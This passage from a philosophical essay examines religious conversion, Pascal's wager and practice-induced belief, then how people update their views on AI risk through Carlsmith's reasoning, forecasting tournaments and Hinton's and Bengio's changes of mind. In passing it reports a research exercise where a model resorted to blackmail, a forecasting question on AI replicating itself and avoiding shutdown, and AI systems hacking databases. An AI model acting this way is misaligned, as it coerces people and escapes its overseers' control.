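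De Cruz thinks converts have some evidence that other people lack, because they know from experience that their religious beliefs can change. This should make them more open to people who disagree with them. Blanchard and Paul answer that no one needs to convert to know that their religious beliefs can change. Their sceptic refuses to try religious practice because he knows that it could change him.

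They are right that people already know change is possible. But if Catherine was confident that there is no God and is now confident that there is one, she also knows that she has been confidently wrong about God at least once, either then or now, while Miguel may never have been. This supports De Cruz's view that converts have a special reason for humility, although Catherine can't tell from this which view was mistaken.

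Blanchard and Paul also say that De Cruz's point doesn't address disagreement with possible future selves. The beliefs of a possible future self seem to be much weaker evidence than those of a former self. Almost anyone could have become a Scientologist or a Marxist under some circumstances, and people can't adjust their beliefs toward those of everyone they might have been. But Catherine's former self actually existed and weighed the arguments with some care.

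A convert may have old letters, essays or a diary that show what she used to believe, and her friends will remember what she used to say. If she can point to a mistake that she would have had to admit at the time, she has a good reason to keep her new view. If she can say only that everything looks different now, she should probably be less confident than she feels.

### When a convert's word counts for more

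Stated reasons help a listener most, because he can examine them without deciding how far to trust the convert. Once Miguel has read and checked Catherine's arguments, the fact that she was once an atheist adds little. He should be more careful with reasons he can't check, such as a vision or a sense of presence. Then he has to ask how often people have such experiences when nothing divine is there.

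It also helps to hear from people who have changed their minds in the opposite direction, and to compare rates instead of numbers. Suppose a profession has 800 atheists and 200 theists. Over ten years, 16 of the atheists become theists and 10 of the theists become atheists. Someone who counted only the converts would wrongly conclude that atheists were more likely to change their minds, when only 2% of them did, compared with 5% of the theists. Even the rates need some caution, because theists in a mostly atheist profession may find it convenient to agree with their colleagues.

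A change of mind is more impressive when it goes against the convert's interests. A pastor who stops believing in God may lose his salary, his house and most of his friends, so he probably didn't stop because it suited him. People make a similar point about Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible and who now warn about its dangers. But interests aren't always easy to see from outside. The pastor may have wanted to leave his job for years, or may already have a publisher for a memoir.

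Even a real sacrifice mainly shows that someone is sincere. People have died for creeds that contradict one another, so some of them died for a false one. If the pastor gave up his house because an argument about the problem of evil persuaded him, his congregation should believe that he is sincere and then assess the argument itself.

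## Can belief be acquired through practice, as Pascal advised?

An outsider can assess an argument about the problem of evil without joining or leaving a church. But some believers say that people appreciate the best reasons for their faith only after living as believers for a while. The most famous advice to live this way first comes from the *Pensées*, the notes of the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal for a defence of Christianity that he never finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes Ian Hacking's description of the relevant pages as two pieces of paper with handwriting going in all directions, full of erasures and insertions. This may be why parts of them are so hard to interpret.

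The advice follows an argument that philosophers call Pascal's wager. Pascal supposes that reason can't settle whether God exists, and asks what a person stands to gain or lose by believing. The table below applies this to the sceptic, who earlier rated a converted life at 2 and his present life at 6:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 2 |
| Wager against God | 6 | 6 |

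If his credence in God is 0.1, wagering for God has an expected utility of 0.1 × ∞ + 0.9 × 2, which is infinite, while wagering against God is worth 6. Any other finite credence above zero gives the same result.

Critics reply that other religions offer infinite rewards too, and that nobody can believe both that Jesus is God and that he isn't. Anderson and Collette (2018), in *Wagering With and Without Pascal*, discuss Alan Hájek's objection that the sceptic would do just as well to toss a coin and wager for God only if it landed heads, since half of infinity is still infinity. They call this a sophism. If heaven lasted 10,000 good years, tossing the coin would clearly halve the sceptic's prospects, and they don't see why tossing it would be wiser if heaven lasted longer. The objection about other religions is harder to answer, and it applies to practice as well as to belief.

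### Holy water and masses

Pascal imagines an unbeliever who accepts the wager but says, “I am made in such a way that I cannot believe,” and asks what he should do. Pascal tells him to copy people who were once in his position. In Roger Ariew's translation, they “acted as if they believed, took holy water, had masses said”, and doing the same “will make you believe naturally and mechanically”.

Pascal advised the unbeliever to take up religious practice, not to believe at will. He followed Jansenism, a movement within Catholicism, and regarded saving faith as a gift from God. Davis writes in *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief* that, for Pascal, believing in God involves living religiously as well as believing that God exists. The unbeliever can start living religiously today, much as he might start piano lessons, and hope that the rest follows.

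Ariew's "mechanically" translates the French verb *abêtira*, which means roughly "will make you stupid" or "will make you like a beast". Taken literally, Pascal seems to be telling the unbeliever to dull his mind until he stops objecting. Ariew and another translator, A. J. Krailsheimer, read the word more kindly, as meaning that people are partly animals or machines and that this part of them has to do its work too. Anderson and Collette agree, and cite another of Pascal's notes, about a parrot that wipes its beak although the beak is clean.

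The kinder reading is probably correct, since Pascal thought that both the intellect and the will have to change. But Pascal's parrot wipes its beak whether or not there is anything on it, and an unbeliever may worry that a habit of prayer would likewise make him believe whether or not there was a God.

### Clearing the view or creating the belief

Pascal tells the unbeliever that his passions stop him from believing, and that he should work on reducing them instead of looking for more proofs. Anderson and Collette draw on this remark to argue that the unbeliever already has evidence for Christianity. When he asks whether there is any way of seeing the cards, Pascal answers “Scripture and the rest”, which includes the prophecies that Pascal thought Christ had fulfilled. In their view, practice calms the desires that keep the unbeliever from accepting a conclusion he can already see is reasonable,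 but adds nothing to the evidence. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, whom Blanchard and Paul quote, has a similar view of conversion, which he calls “a healing of the disorder of affection that afflicts us”.

A nervous flyer is in a comparable position if she accepts the safety statistics but can't board a plane without feeling sure that it will crash. A course of short flights might bring her beliefs into line with the statistics, and nobody would accuse her of deceiving herself. But the same course would calm the passengers of a dangerous airline. She is right to take it because the statistics show that flying is safe. Likewise, Pascal's advice is only as good as his proofs. Anderson and Collette accept this and admit that the proof from prophecy is rather weak. It is far from clear to anyone who doesn't already believe in Christ that Isaiah was writing about him.

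On the other reading, practice produces belief regardless of the evidence. The philosopher J. L. Mackie took the advice this way and, as Feser (2025) reports, accused Pascal of recommending self-deception. Mackie thinks Pascal can't reply that the unbeliever is working towards a deeper wisdom, because the wager starts from the claim that reason can't decide whether God exists. Given that claim, Pascal can hardly promise in advance that the result will be wisdom.

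*Religious Conversion, Self Deception, and Pascals Wager* defends Pascal by comparing two ways of trying to believe that the Earth is flat. Someone could go to a hypnotist, or he could join the Flat Earth Society and look for evidence there. It argues that Pascal's advice resembles joining the society, and so isn't self-deception. That seems fair to Pascal's intentions, but the example is worrying because a new member who spends a year reading the society's pamphlets, among friends who believe them, may sincerely come to find the evidence impressive.

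The two readings lead to different predictions. If practice only calms the passions, fasting and prayer in any tradition should calm them, and people who fast as Muslims should become readier to accept Pascal's proofs of Christianity. If people instead tend to come to believe the religion they practise, practice does more than remove an obstacle to belief.

T. M. Luhrmann joined occult groups in England to find out why so many educated professionals took magic seriously. She went to their meetings, read their books and took part in their rites. As Anderson and Collette summarise her 1989 book, *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft*, she began to believe that she was seeing druids, felt magical power flow through her body and had a strong sense that the ancient gods were real. Her account fits the second reading better, though it is only one person's and is mostly about experiences. Anderson and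 Collette say that, on Pascal's view, different kinds of practice wouldn't produce different *rational* beliefs. Pascal could therefore say that a belief in druids wasn't rational, but someone in the middle of such training might be unable to tell.

### Garber's undetectable difference

Daniel Garber (2009), in *What Happens after Pascal’s Wager*, reads Pascal as offering evidence that people can appreciate only after they commit to looking for God. Pascal writes that there is “enough light for those who desire only to see”, and enough darkness for everyone else. The wager gives the unbeliever a motive to put himself in a position where he might appreciate this evidence.

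Garber worries about how reliably practice produces belief. As Blanchard and Paul explain his argument, whether or not God exists, practice makes it very likely that the wagerer will come to believe in God and that his belief will be rational by the standards he has by then. But the process that led him to that belief was sound only if God exists.

| | If God exists | If God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
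| He comes to believe | Very likely | Very likely |
| His belief looks rational to him | Yes | Yes |
| His belief is true | Yes | No |
| The process was sound | Yes | No |

The wagerer can observe only the first two rows, which are the same in both columns. Garber may be overestimating how well practice works, since some people go to church for years without coming to believe. If practice led to belief much more often when God exists, the wagerer's conversion would be some evidence that God exists, as with any conversion one foresees. But he has no way to compare the two columns.

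Harris says in *The Empty Wager* that to believe in God, a person must think she wouldn't believe in him if he didn't exist. That is too strict as a general account of belief, because people hold many opinions without considering how they got them. But it does fit a wagerer who remembers his plan. If he thinks taking holy water would have convinced him whether or not God exists, he will find it hard to trust his belief unless he forgets how he acquired it.

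In *Can Wanting to Believe Make Us Believers?*, an interview with Gutting (2014), Garber says he would like to believe, because he sees intelligent people who get great comfort from their faith. William James suggested that God would probably shut out people who believed for the sake of the reward, but this doesn't trouble Garber. If practice allowed someone to appreciate that God exists, he asks, why should God complain? He does fear corrupting his soul by talking himself into something because he wants it to be true, which he calls “a kind of damnation in this life” for a philosopher.

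In an earlier essay, which Anderson and Collette quote, Garber contrasts religious practice with the move from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's, which he considers a rational conversion. Garber thinks that if Pascal's reasons were of the same kind, they would persuade him now and he wouldn't need to go through the motions first. The contrast is slightly too sharp if van Fraassen is right that new scientific theories can also seem absurd before people accept them. Still, an astronomer could study Copernicus's arguments without living as a Copernican.

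Garber also considers someone who has already practised and now believes. Blanchard and Paul report that he advises the believer to go on believing but to keep reviewing the evidence, because the believer may be “in the grips of a cognitive illusion”. The believer should be extremely cautious about relying on his new assumptions when the stakes are high. For example, he could give up meat for Lent without much thought but should hesitate before refusing a blood transfusion.

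The advice about action seems right, although Pascal would have disliked it because he thought the infinite prize made it reasonable to "give everything". The advice about belief is harder to accept, because the believer has to review his evidence with a mind that practice has changed, and he may well approve of it every time. If he thinks practice would have convinced him anyway, he should return to his old credence unless he has found something he can check in another way. He would probably learn more by going through his reasons with a friend who hasn't taken up the practice.

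### Who receives the reward?

The wager appeals to self-interest, but Rebecca Chan (2019), in *Transformed By Faith*, doubts that the unbeliever would benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she separates two senses of being the same person. The unbeliever survives his conversion in the metaphysical sense, but his practical identity, which includes his core preferences, life goals and way of getting about in the world, may not. Chan thinks self-interest depends on practical identity. If so, the convert's infinite happiness doesn't benefit the unbeliever, because it goes to someone he doesn't identify with.

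She doesn't need to claim that converting kills anyone. *Animal Interrupted*, whose subtitle is a joke that accepting Pascal's wager might be the last thing you ever do, contrasts two accounts of what it takes for a person to survive. According to animalism, people are organisms, and a convert is plainly the same organism as before. The main rival requires some kind of psychological continuity, which most converts also seem to have, since they keep their memories and most of their everyday opinions.

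The infinite reward makes Chan's objection harder to defend. If the unbeliever gives the convert's happiness even a small weight, as Pettigrew's method allows, he should wager for God, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. Chan therefore has to say that the convert's happiness has zero weight, and few people are so indifferent to their converted selves. If the sceptic heard that he would convert and then have toothache for a year, he would surely think the toothache was bad news for him.

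The objection is stronger if the reward is large but finite. Suppose heaven is worth 1,000 to the convert, the sceptic's credence in God is 0.1, and he gives the convert's happiness a weight of 0.01. Heaven then adds only 1 to the value of wagering, too little to close the gap between 2 and 6. The objection is weaker against versions of the wager that threaten unbelievers with punishment, because a sceptic who stayed as he was would be punished himself. It is weakest for someone like Garber, who already wants to believe and might see the convert as the person he had hoped to become.

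### Training and indoctrination

Believers can point out that a lot of ordinary knowledge comes only with practice. A medical student looking at her first chest X-rays sees ribs and grey smudges, but after several hundred, with a radiologist beside her, she can pick out a tumour. A music student learns to hear a change of key. In *Conversion, Self-Discovery and Moral Change*, Cottingham compares philosophers of religion who study only abstract arguments for God to philosophers of music who study only musicologists' theories and ignore how music transforms the people who experience it.

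These examples show that evidence isn't bad just because an untrained person can't see it. Like the wagerer, the medical student has to trust her teachers before she can see what they see. (So does Callard's aspiring music lover.) But other people can find out whether the medical student is right. Suppose biopsies have established that 50 of 100 patients have a tumour, and two students read all the X-rays. The numbers are invented:

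| | Tumours reported in the 50 patients who have one | Tumours reported in the 50 who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Either student before training | 25 | 25 |
| First student after training | 45 | 5 |
| Second student after training | 45 | 45 |

The first student has learned to recognise tumours, and the second has learned to see them almost everywhere. Both may feel equally sure, but even someone who has never looked at an X-ray can tell which student is which by comparing their reports with the biopsies.

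Nobody can test a convert's new perception this way, because there is no set of worlds, some with a God and some without, to try it on. Outsiders can still partly check it by asking whether people who practise separately describe the same thing, and whether people in rival traditions have equally vivid experiences of something incompatible. They can also see whether believers become kinder, though that would mainly be evidence that the practice is good for them.

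Successful predictions are another check, and one that Pascal accepted. He writes that anyone can call himself a prophet, but not everyone can point to fulfilled prophecies. This is a good standard as long as the prediction is clear beforehand, could fail, and isn't one that outsiders would have made anyway. If a community tells a newcomer that she will sense a presence after three weeks of silence and little food, she may well sense one, but a psychologist who didn't believe in God might have predicted the same.

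Freedom to leave matters partly because it keeps the other checks working. A medical student can drop out and tell everyone that radiology is a fraud without losing her family. If a group cuts people who leave off from their families, or treats every doubt as a sin, it silences the people best placed to report that the training doesn't work. Whether members are free to leave does not settle whether the group's beliefs are true.

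Someone who is free to leave can also stop practising for a while to see whether her belief lasts, although the result may be hard to interpret. If her faith fades after two months without prayer, she may conclude that only the habit was sustaining it, while Pascal would say that her passions had come back.

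## Do views on AI risk change by ordinary updating or by a leap?

People who change their minds about AI risk usually cite arguments and events rather than prayer or visions, so the change looks like ordinary updating. Updating may not explain every case, though, because some of these people had known the arguments for years and had expected the events that moved them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes his own case in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He first heard of AI risk in 2013 from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether the person meant something like the film *I, Robot*. Later he talked to more people, read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and decided the argument was strong enough to take seriously. He worked at the institute in 2017 and 2018. In 2021 he put the probability of an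 existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards more than doubled it.

### Belief without alarm

For much of this time, Carlsmith believed in the risk without feeling worried. When he thought about nuclear war, he pictured burnt cities, but he had no picture of an AI catastrophe. He asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the colleague suggested "whirling knives".

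At first he treated his calm as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He trusted it less after noticing that he still felt surprised by things he had explicitly predicted. In April 2023, for example, he read about an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town and the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He suddenly felt more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation himself, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

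Carlsmith distinguishes believing something from realising it. Everyone knows that they will die, but a patient who sees her scans may feel that she has only just found out. This is close to what Paul means by an epistemically transformative experience. A soldier learns something about casualties that a journalist with the correct figures doesn't know, but it is mainly how bad a war is, which has little bearing on whether another one will start. Similarly, a vivid experience of AI could reasonably make someone care more about a catastrophe without making her think it more likely. Carlsmith thinks such an experience can also bear on the probability, because people may not grasp what a word like "superintelligence" means until they have met something like it.

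Some researchers produce such experiences on purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the alignment-science team at Anthropic, an AI company, on an exercise in which a model resorted to blackmail. The exercise was meant to produce results to describe to policymakers that were “visceral enough to land with people”. That is a reasonable aim, but a story chosen because it is frightening may be weaker evidence than it feels, so a policymaker who hears about the exercise should ask how hard the researchers had to look for the result.

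### How much more worried can someone expect to become?

Carlsmith argues that people should already be as worried as they expect foreseeable progress to make them. He allows that a person can sometimes predict which way she will update. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her surer. But there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will take her from 99% to 0%, and the two possible changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

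This puts a limit on how much more worried a person can expect to become. Let *c* be her present credence in a catastrophe, and let *q* be the chance, as she sees it, that her credence will later reach *k* times *c*. If she trusts her later self to respond properly to evidence, which is when the reflection principle applies, *c* must equal the average of her possible later credences. That average is lowest if her credence falls to zero whenever it doesn't reach *kc*. So

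*c* ≥ *q* × *kc* + (1 − *q*) × 0,

and dividing both sides by *kc* gives *q* ≤ 1/*k*. The limit also covers the chance of ever reaching *kc*, even briefly, because once she is there she should expect to stay there on average.

A person with a credence of 1% in catastrophe should therefore think there is at most a 50% chance that she will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that she will ever reach 10%. The limit applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a probability of 0.01%, so she should think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever raise that to 1%.

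Carlsmith's main example, written when GPT-4 was new, concerns a future model called GPT-6:

| | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 is "scary smart" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 is not | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Overall credence in catastrophe | | | 0.42 |

Someone with these credences can reasonably think it 80% likely that she will become more worried, because her credence would rise by only 8 points, from 42% to 50%, whereas a disappointing GPT-6 would lower it by 32. Reaching 50% means multiplying her credence by about 1.19, so the probability she assigns to getting there can be at most 1/1.19, or 84%, and 80% is within that limit.

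Now suppose that GPT-6 seems remote to her, and she guesses that the chance of catastrophe would be only 20% if it were scary smart. Her overall credence is then 16% + 2% = 18%. If GPT-6 arrives, is as smart as she predicted, and frightens her into raising her credence to 50%, her credence has grown 2.8-fold. She should have given a rise that large at most a 36% chance beforehand, but she was 80% sure of the event that caused it.

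Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in 2021. He gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be developed by 2070, so his overall 5% risk estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI existed. When he imagined actually facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that estimate implied.

The limit is strictest for confident sceptics. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher David Thorstad, who once suggested that the risk was 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should think she has at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If seeing a very good GPT-6 would raise her estimate to 1%, she should now think such a model is almost impossible.

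OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so people who wrote down their expectations can now compare them with their reactions. The newsletter *AI #185* calls it a very good model. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) is not keeping pace with their capabilities. A person who was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be scary smart had already taken most of the news about its quality into account, but she may not have accounted for Pachocki's warning. How much the warning should change her view depends on how likely she had thought it was that the developer's own chief scientist would say this.

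### When growing worry is no mistake

Carlsmith says that people should usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe. An atheist expects that God will not appear in a tower of flames tomorrow, and each day that passes without this happening should make her very slightly surer of her atheism. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to grow calmer as reassuring evidence comes in. If she instead expects to become more alarmed, her current probability estimate may be too low.

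There are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits one of them to the AI researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so in a mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her credence that she will die is therefore 8%, and she is 80% sure that in a mile it will have risen to 10%. Since her credence will otherwise fall to zero, 80% is the highest probability she can consistently give to that rise. Someone who thinks powerful AI is probably coming but probably safe may be in a similar position, and can expect to become somewhat more worried before becoming less worried. But the woman can't expect to go from 8% to 50% just because she didn't see the sign.

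The limit doesn't apply to reactions that a person has reason to distrust, such as a nervous flyer's certainty that the plane will crash. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI, who will have seen more of it. He says he would have to trust that future self equally if it turned out to be less frightened than he is now.

A person's probabilities may also be too rough for this kind of calculation. Carlsmith imagines someone who, when asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰ and then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. According to the limit, a change that large should almost never happen, but hers shows only that she never had a precise credence. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related objection. Suppose someone knows that one side of a die has a star and that three others might. She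 can put the chance of rolling a star between 1/6 and 4/6 without choosing a single number. If she later learns that all four sides have stars, her lower figure quadruples, but she has broken no rule because she never assigned a probability to learning this. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly of this kind.

This is a good reason not to call people irrational for moving from 5% to 12%, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who says 0.00002% and acts on it. Carlsmith advises people who discover that their old number was silly to say "oops" and adopt a better one, no matter how bad this makes their earlier self look.

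### Eight weeks of argument

If arguments changed people's minds the way evidence should, one might expect well-informed people who disagree about AI to move closer to agreement after discussing it. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes a test of this. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The worried group were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events.

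For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
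|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that even these small changes weren't due to the arguments. To close the remaining gap by conditionalizing, moving from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. Their main disagreement wasn't about the next few years either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. But the groups expected the answer to a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

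They disagreed more about what would happen later. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the institute asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the median probability was 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the sceptics.

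The groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for many large mammals when humans appeared. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. Since the groups had different epistemic standards, including how far they trusted long arguments, it isn't surprising that exchanging arguments did so little.

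One reader of the institute's post asked whether the worried group trusts long arguments in general or only about AI. The question is a useful test because someone who accepts an eight-step argument about AI but would reject one about the economy may be making an exception for a conclusion she already holds. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. That explains why the worried group uses long arguments, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

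*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier and larger tournament, in which neither side changed the other's views much in four months. The paper says this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The second explanation fits the finding that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how worried others were.

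That may be right, but people who keep their view haven't always failed to update. A participant who has already heard an argument and allowed for it has no reason to change her view when she hears it again. She does learn that intelligent people still disagree after hearing her side, but neither group seems to have given this much weight. The groups couldn't settle their disagreement by comparing track records either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and both had underestimated AI progress.

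### Newcomers and regular forecasters

People who haven't heard the arguments before change their views more easily. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a Harvard audience before and after an event with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%, though 61% didn't change their answer.

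| Familiarity with the topic | Number of people | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The speaker helped write the study, the audience had chosen to attend, and the 20% of experts were two people. Some people whose answers went up may also have felt that a higher answer was expected. Still, we would expect this pattern if the talk gave newcomers arguments that the others already had.

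The newcomers went up by 12 points on average. This need not break the rule that expected changes should cancel out, because they all heard the same talk. If it was more convincing than they had expected, they would all have moved in the same direction without anyone making a mistake. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 was likewise a single surprise shared by millions of people. The rule applies more strongly to a newcomer who sees these figures before hearing such a talk. She can predict that it will probably make her more worried, so she should either become a little more worried now or decide that its effect has more to do with the speaker's skill than with AI.

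Regular forecasters have also changed their views, though their forecasts are mostly about the speed and importance of AI, not its danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 panellists repeated a forecast from nine months earlier of how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the panel stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more than that. This looks like gradual revision, with hardly any conversions.

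In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. One reason for the change was a new version of METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. By August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

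Kokotajlo had moved the other way in 2025, when his median for human-level AI went from 2027 to about the end of 2029. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found the same reversal in his colleague Eli Lifland. Its author treats such patterns as a clue to how his own views may soon change, and so as a reason to change them now. Carlsmith gives the same advice, but it can go wrong. Anyone who had extended the 2025 trend would have moved to later dates just before the forecasters moved back to earlier ones.

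Changing direction once or twice is consistent with following the evidence, but swinging back and forth every week isn't. A person who puts the risk at 20% can give herself at most a 2/3 chance of reaching 30%. If she gets there, she can give at most a 7/8 chance to falling back to 20%, since her credence in safety would have to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%. Yet Carlsmith says his own worry varies from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only some of their evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about.

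### Bengio, Hinton and the sceptics

The best-known changes of mind are Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. What language models could do had impressed him, and he had come to think that digital networks may learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can share what each has learned. Bengio told the US Senate that July that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might come within years.

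On these accounts, the speed of progress surprised both men, so they shortened their timelines and became worried. Someone in Grace's boat should react the same way on learning that the waterfall is much closer than she thought. But Bengio has also said that he had known about the concerns for years and paid them too little attention, partly because it is unpleasant to think that one's life's work might do harm. If so, he changed his view partly by looking properly at evidence he already had.

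Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the same research, but he isn't persuaded by their warnings about AI. He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text don't understand the physical world and can't plan well, and that an intelligent machine needn't want to dominate anyone. The success of language models counts against his first reason but has little bearing on the second. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, because they remain unreliable. Yet he signed the open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He can worry about the harm unreliable systems might do without expecting them to become highly intelligent, so his doubts about progress are a poor guide to how dangerous he thinks AI is.

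Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, says he has updated in the opposite direction from Hinton. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* quotes him as saying that people around him have always claimed, since 2017, that human-level AI was two years away. He takes this as a reason to think that AI will spread gradually, as other general-purpose technologies have. The failed predictions are good evidence that the people who made them are unreliable forecasters, but weaker evidence about the next ten years, because a forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2019 would have failed whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130.

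### How slow evidence can produce a sudden change

Hinton's change of mind, which he described as sudden, may still have come from ordinary updating. In *The Computations Underlying Religious Conversion*, the psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2023) offers a Bayesian model that fits William James's idea of a sudden conversion completing a gradual change. A person in the model has rival views of the world, accepts whichever one currently does best, and converts when the new view overtakes the old one.

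Suppose a woman starts with a credence of 2% in some claim, and then receives six independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is true. The numbers are invented:

| Pieces of evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% |

A friend who only asks whether she believes the claim will hear "no" until the sixth piece of evidence and then "yes", even though the sixth was no stronger than the others. At the start, she should have given herself at most a 3.5% chance of ever getting this far, so a run of evidence like this should be rare. But among many people who each give a low credence to a claim, a few could have such a run.

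A single event can also be enough to change someone's worldview. St Paul thought Christianity was false, but according to Rigoli he must already have believed that it would be true if the dead Jesus spoke to him. When he heard the voice on the road, he therefore had reason to convert. Rigoli concludes that nobody can suddenly convert to a view she knows nothing about, because she wouldn't recognise anything as evidence for it. This fits the AI cases, because someone who had never heard the argument for AI risk might have seen ChatGPT as a clever toy, whereas Bengio knew the argument and could recognise ChatGPT as possible evidence for it.

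The model doesn't show that conversions are rational, because people in it accept a view based partly on evidence and partly on what they stand to gain or lose by accepting it. They don't notice this second influence, and the view just seems true to them. For example, a researcher with a large salary from an AI company has something to lose by concluding that her work is dangerous, and so does someone whose friends all work on AI safety if he concludes that AI isn't dangerous.

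Other people's opinions, especially those of leaders, also count as evidence in the model. Missionaries often tried to convert rulers first for this reason. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Learning from one's peers is sensible, but it is easy to count the same evidence twice. If ten researchers become worried because Hinton did, their changes of mind add little evidence to his.

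### Telling an update from a leap

It is more useful to ask how a person would have responded to different evidence than how quickly their view changed, since a sudden change may be an update and a gradual one may not be. Carlsmith once heard someone who was worried about AI say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. That can't be right, because if an alarming result from an experiment would raise his credence, a reassuring result from the same experiment must lower it. A sceptic makes a matching mistake if she says that no machine can do some task and then, once a machine does it, decides that the task never required intelligence.

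Someone who updates on evidence will usually find that some of it counts against her view. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* revises its estimate premise by premise. It reports less confidence that intelligence makes AI morally good, because more intelligent systems had still done things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into databases. But it reports more optimism that people would notice a dangerous AI in time to stop it. Two decimal places seem far too precise for such an estimate, but readers can see which facts changed it and in which direction.

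People can also change their estimates without new evidence. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader gave his forecasts, then corrected them after thinking more carefully and added that his views were not very stable on reflection. Carlsmith moved away from 5% partly because he noticed that the figure didn't fit his other beliefs. These corrections didn't come from conditionalizing on new evidence, but it would be odd to call them leaps, because both men were correcting mistakes by standards they already accepted.

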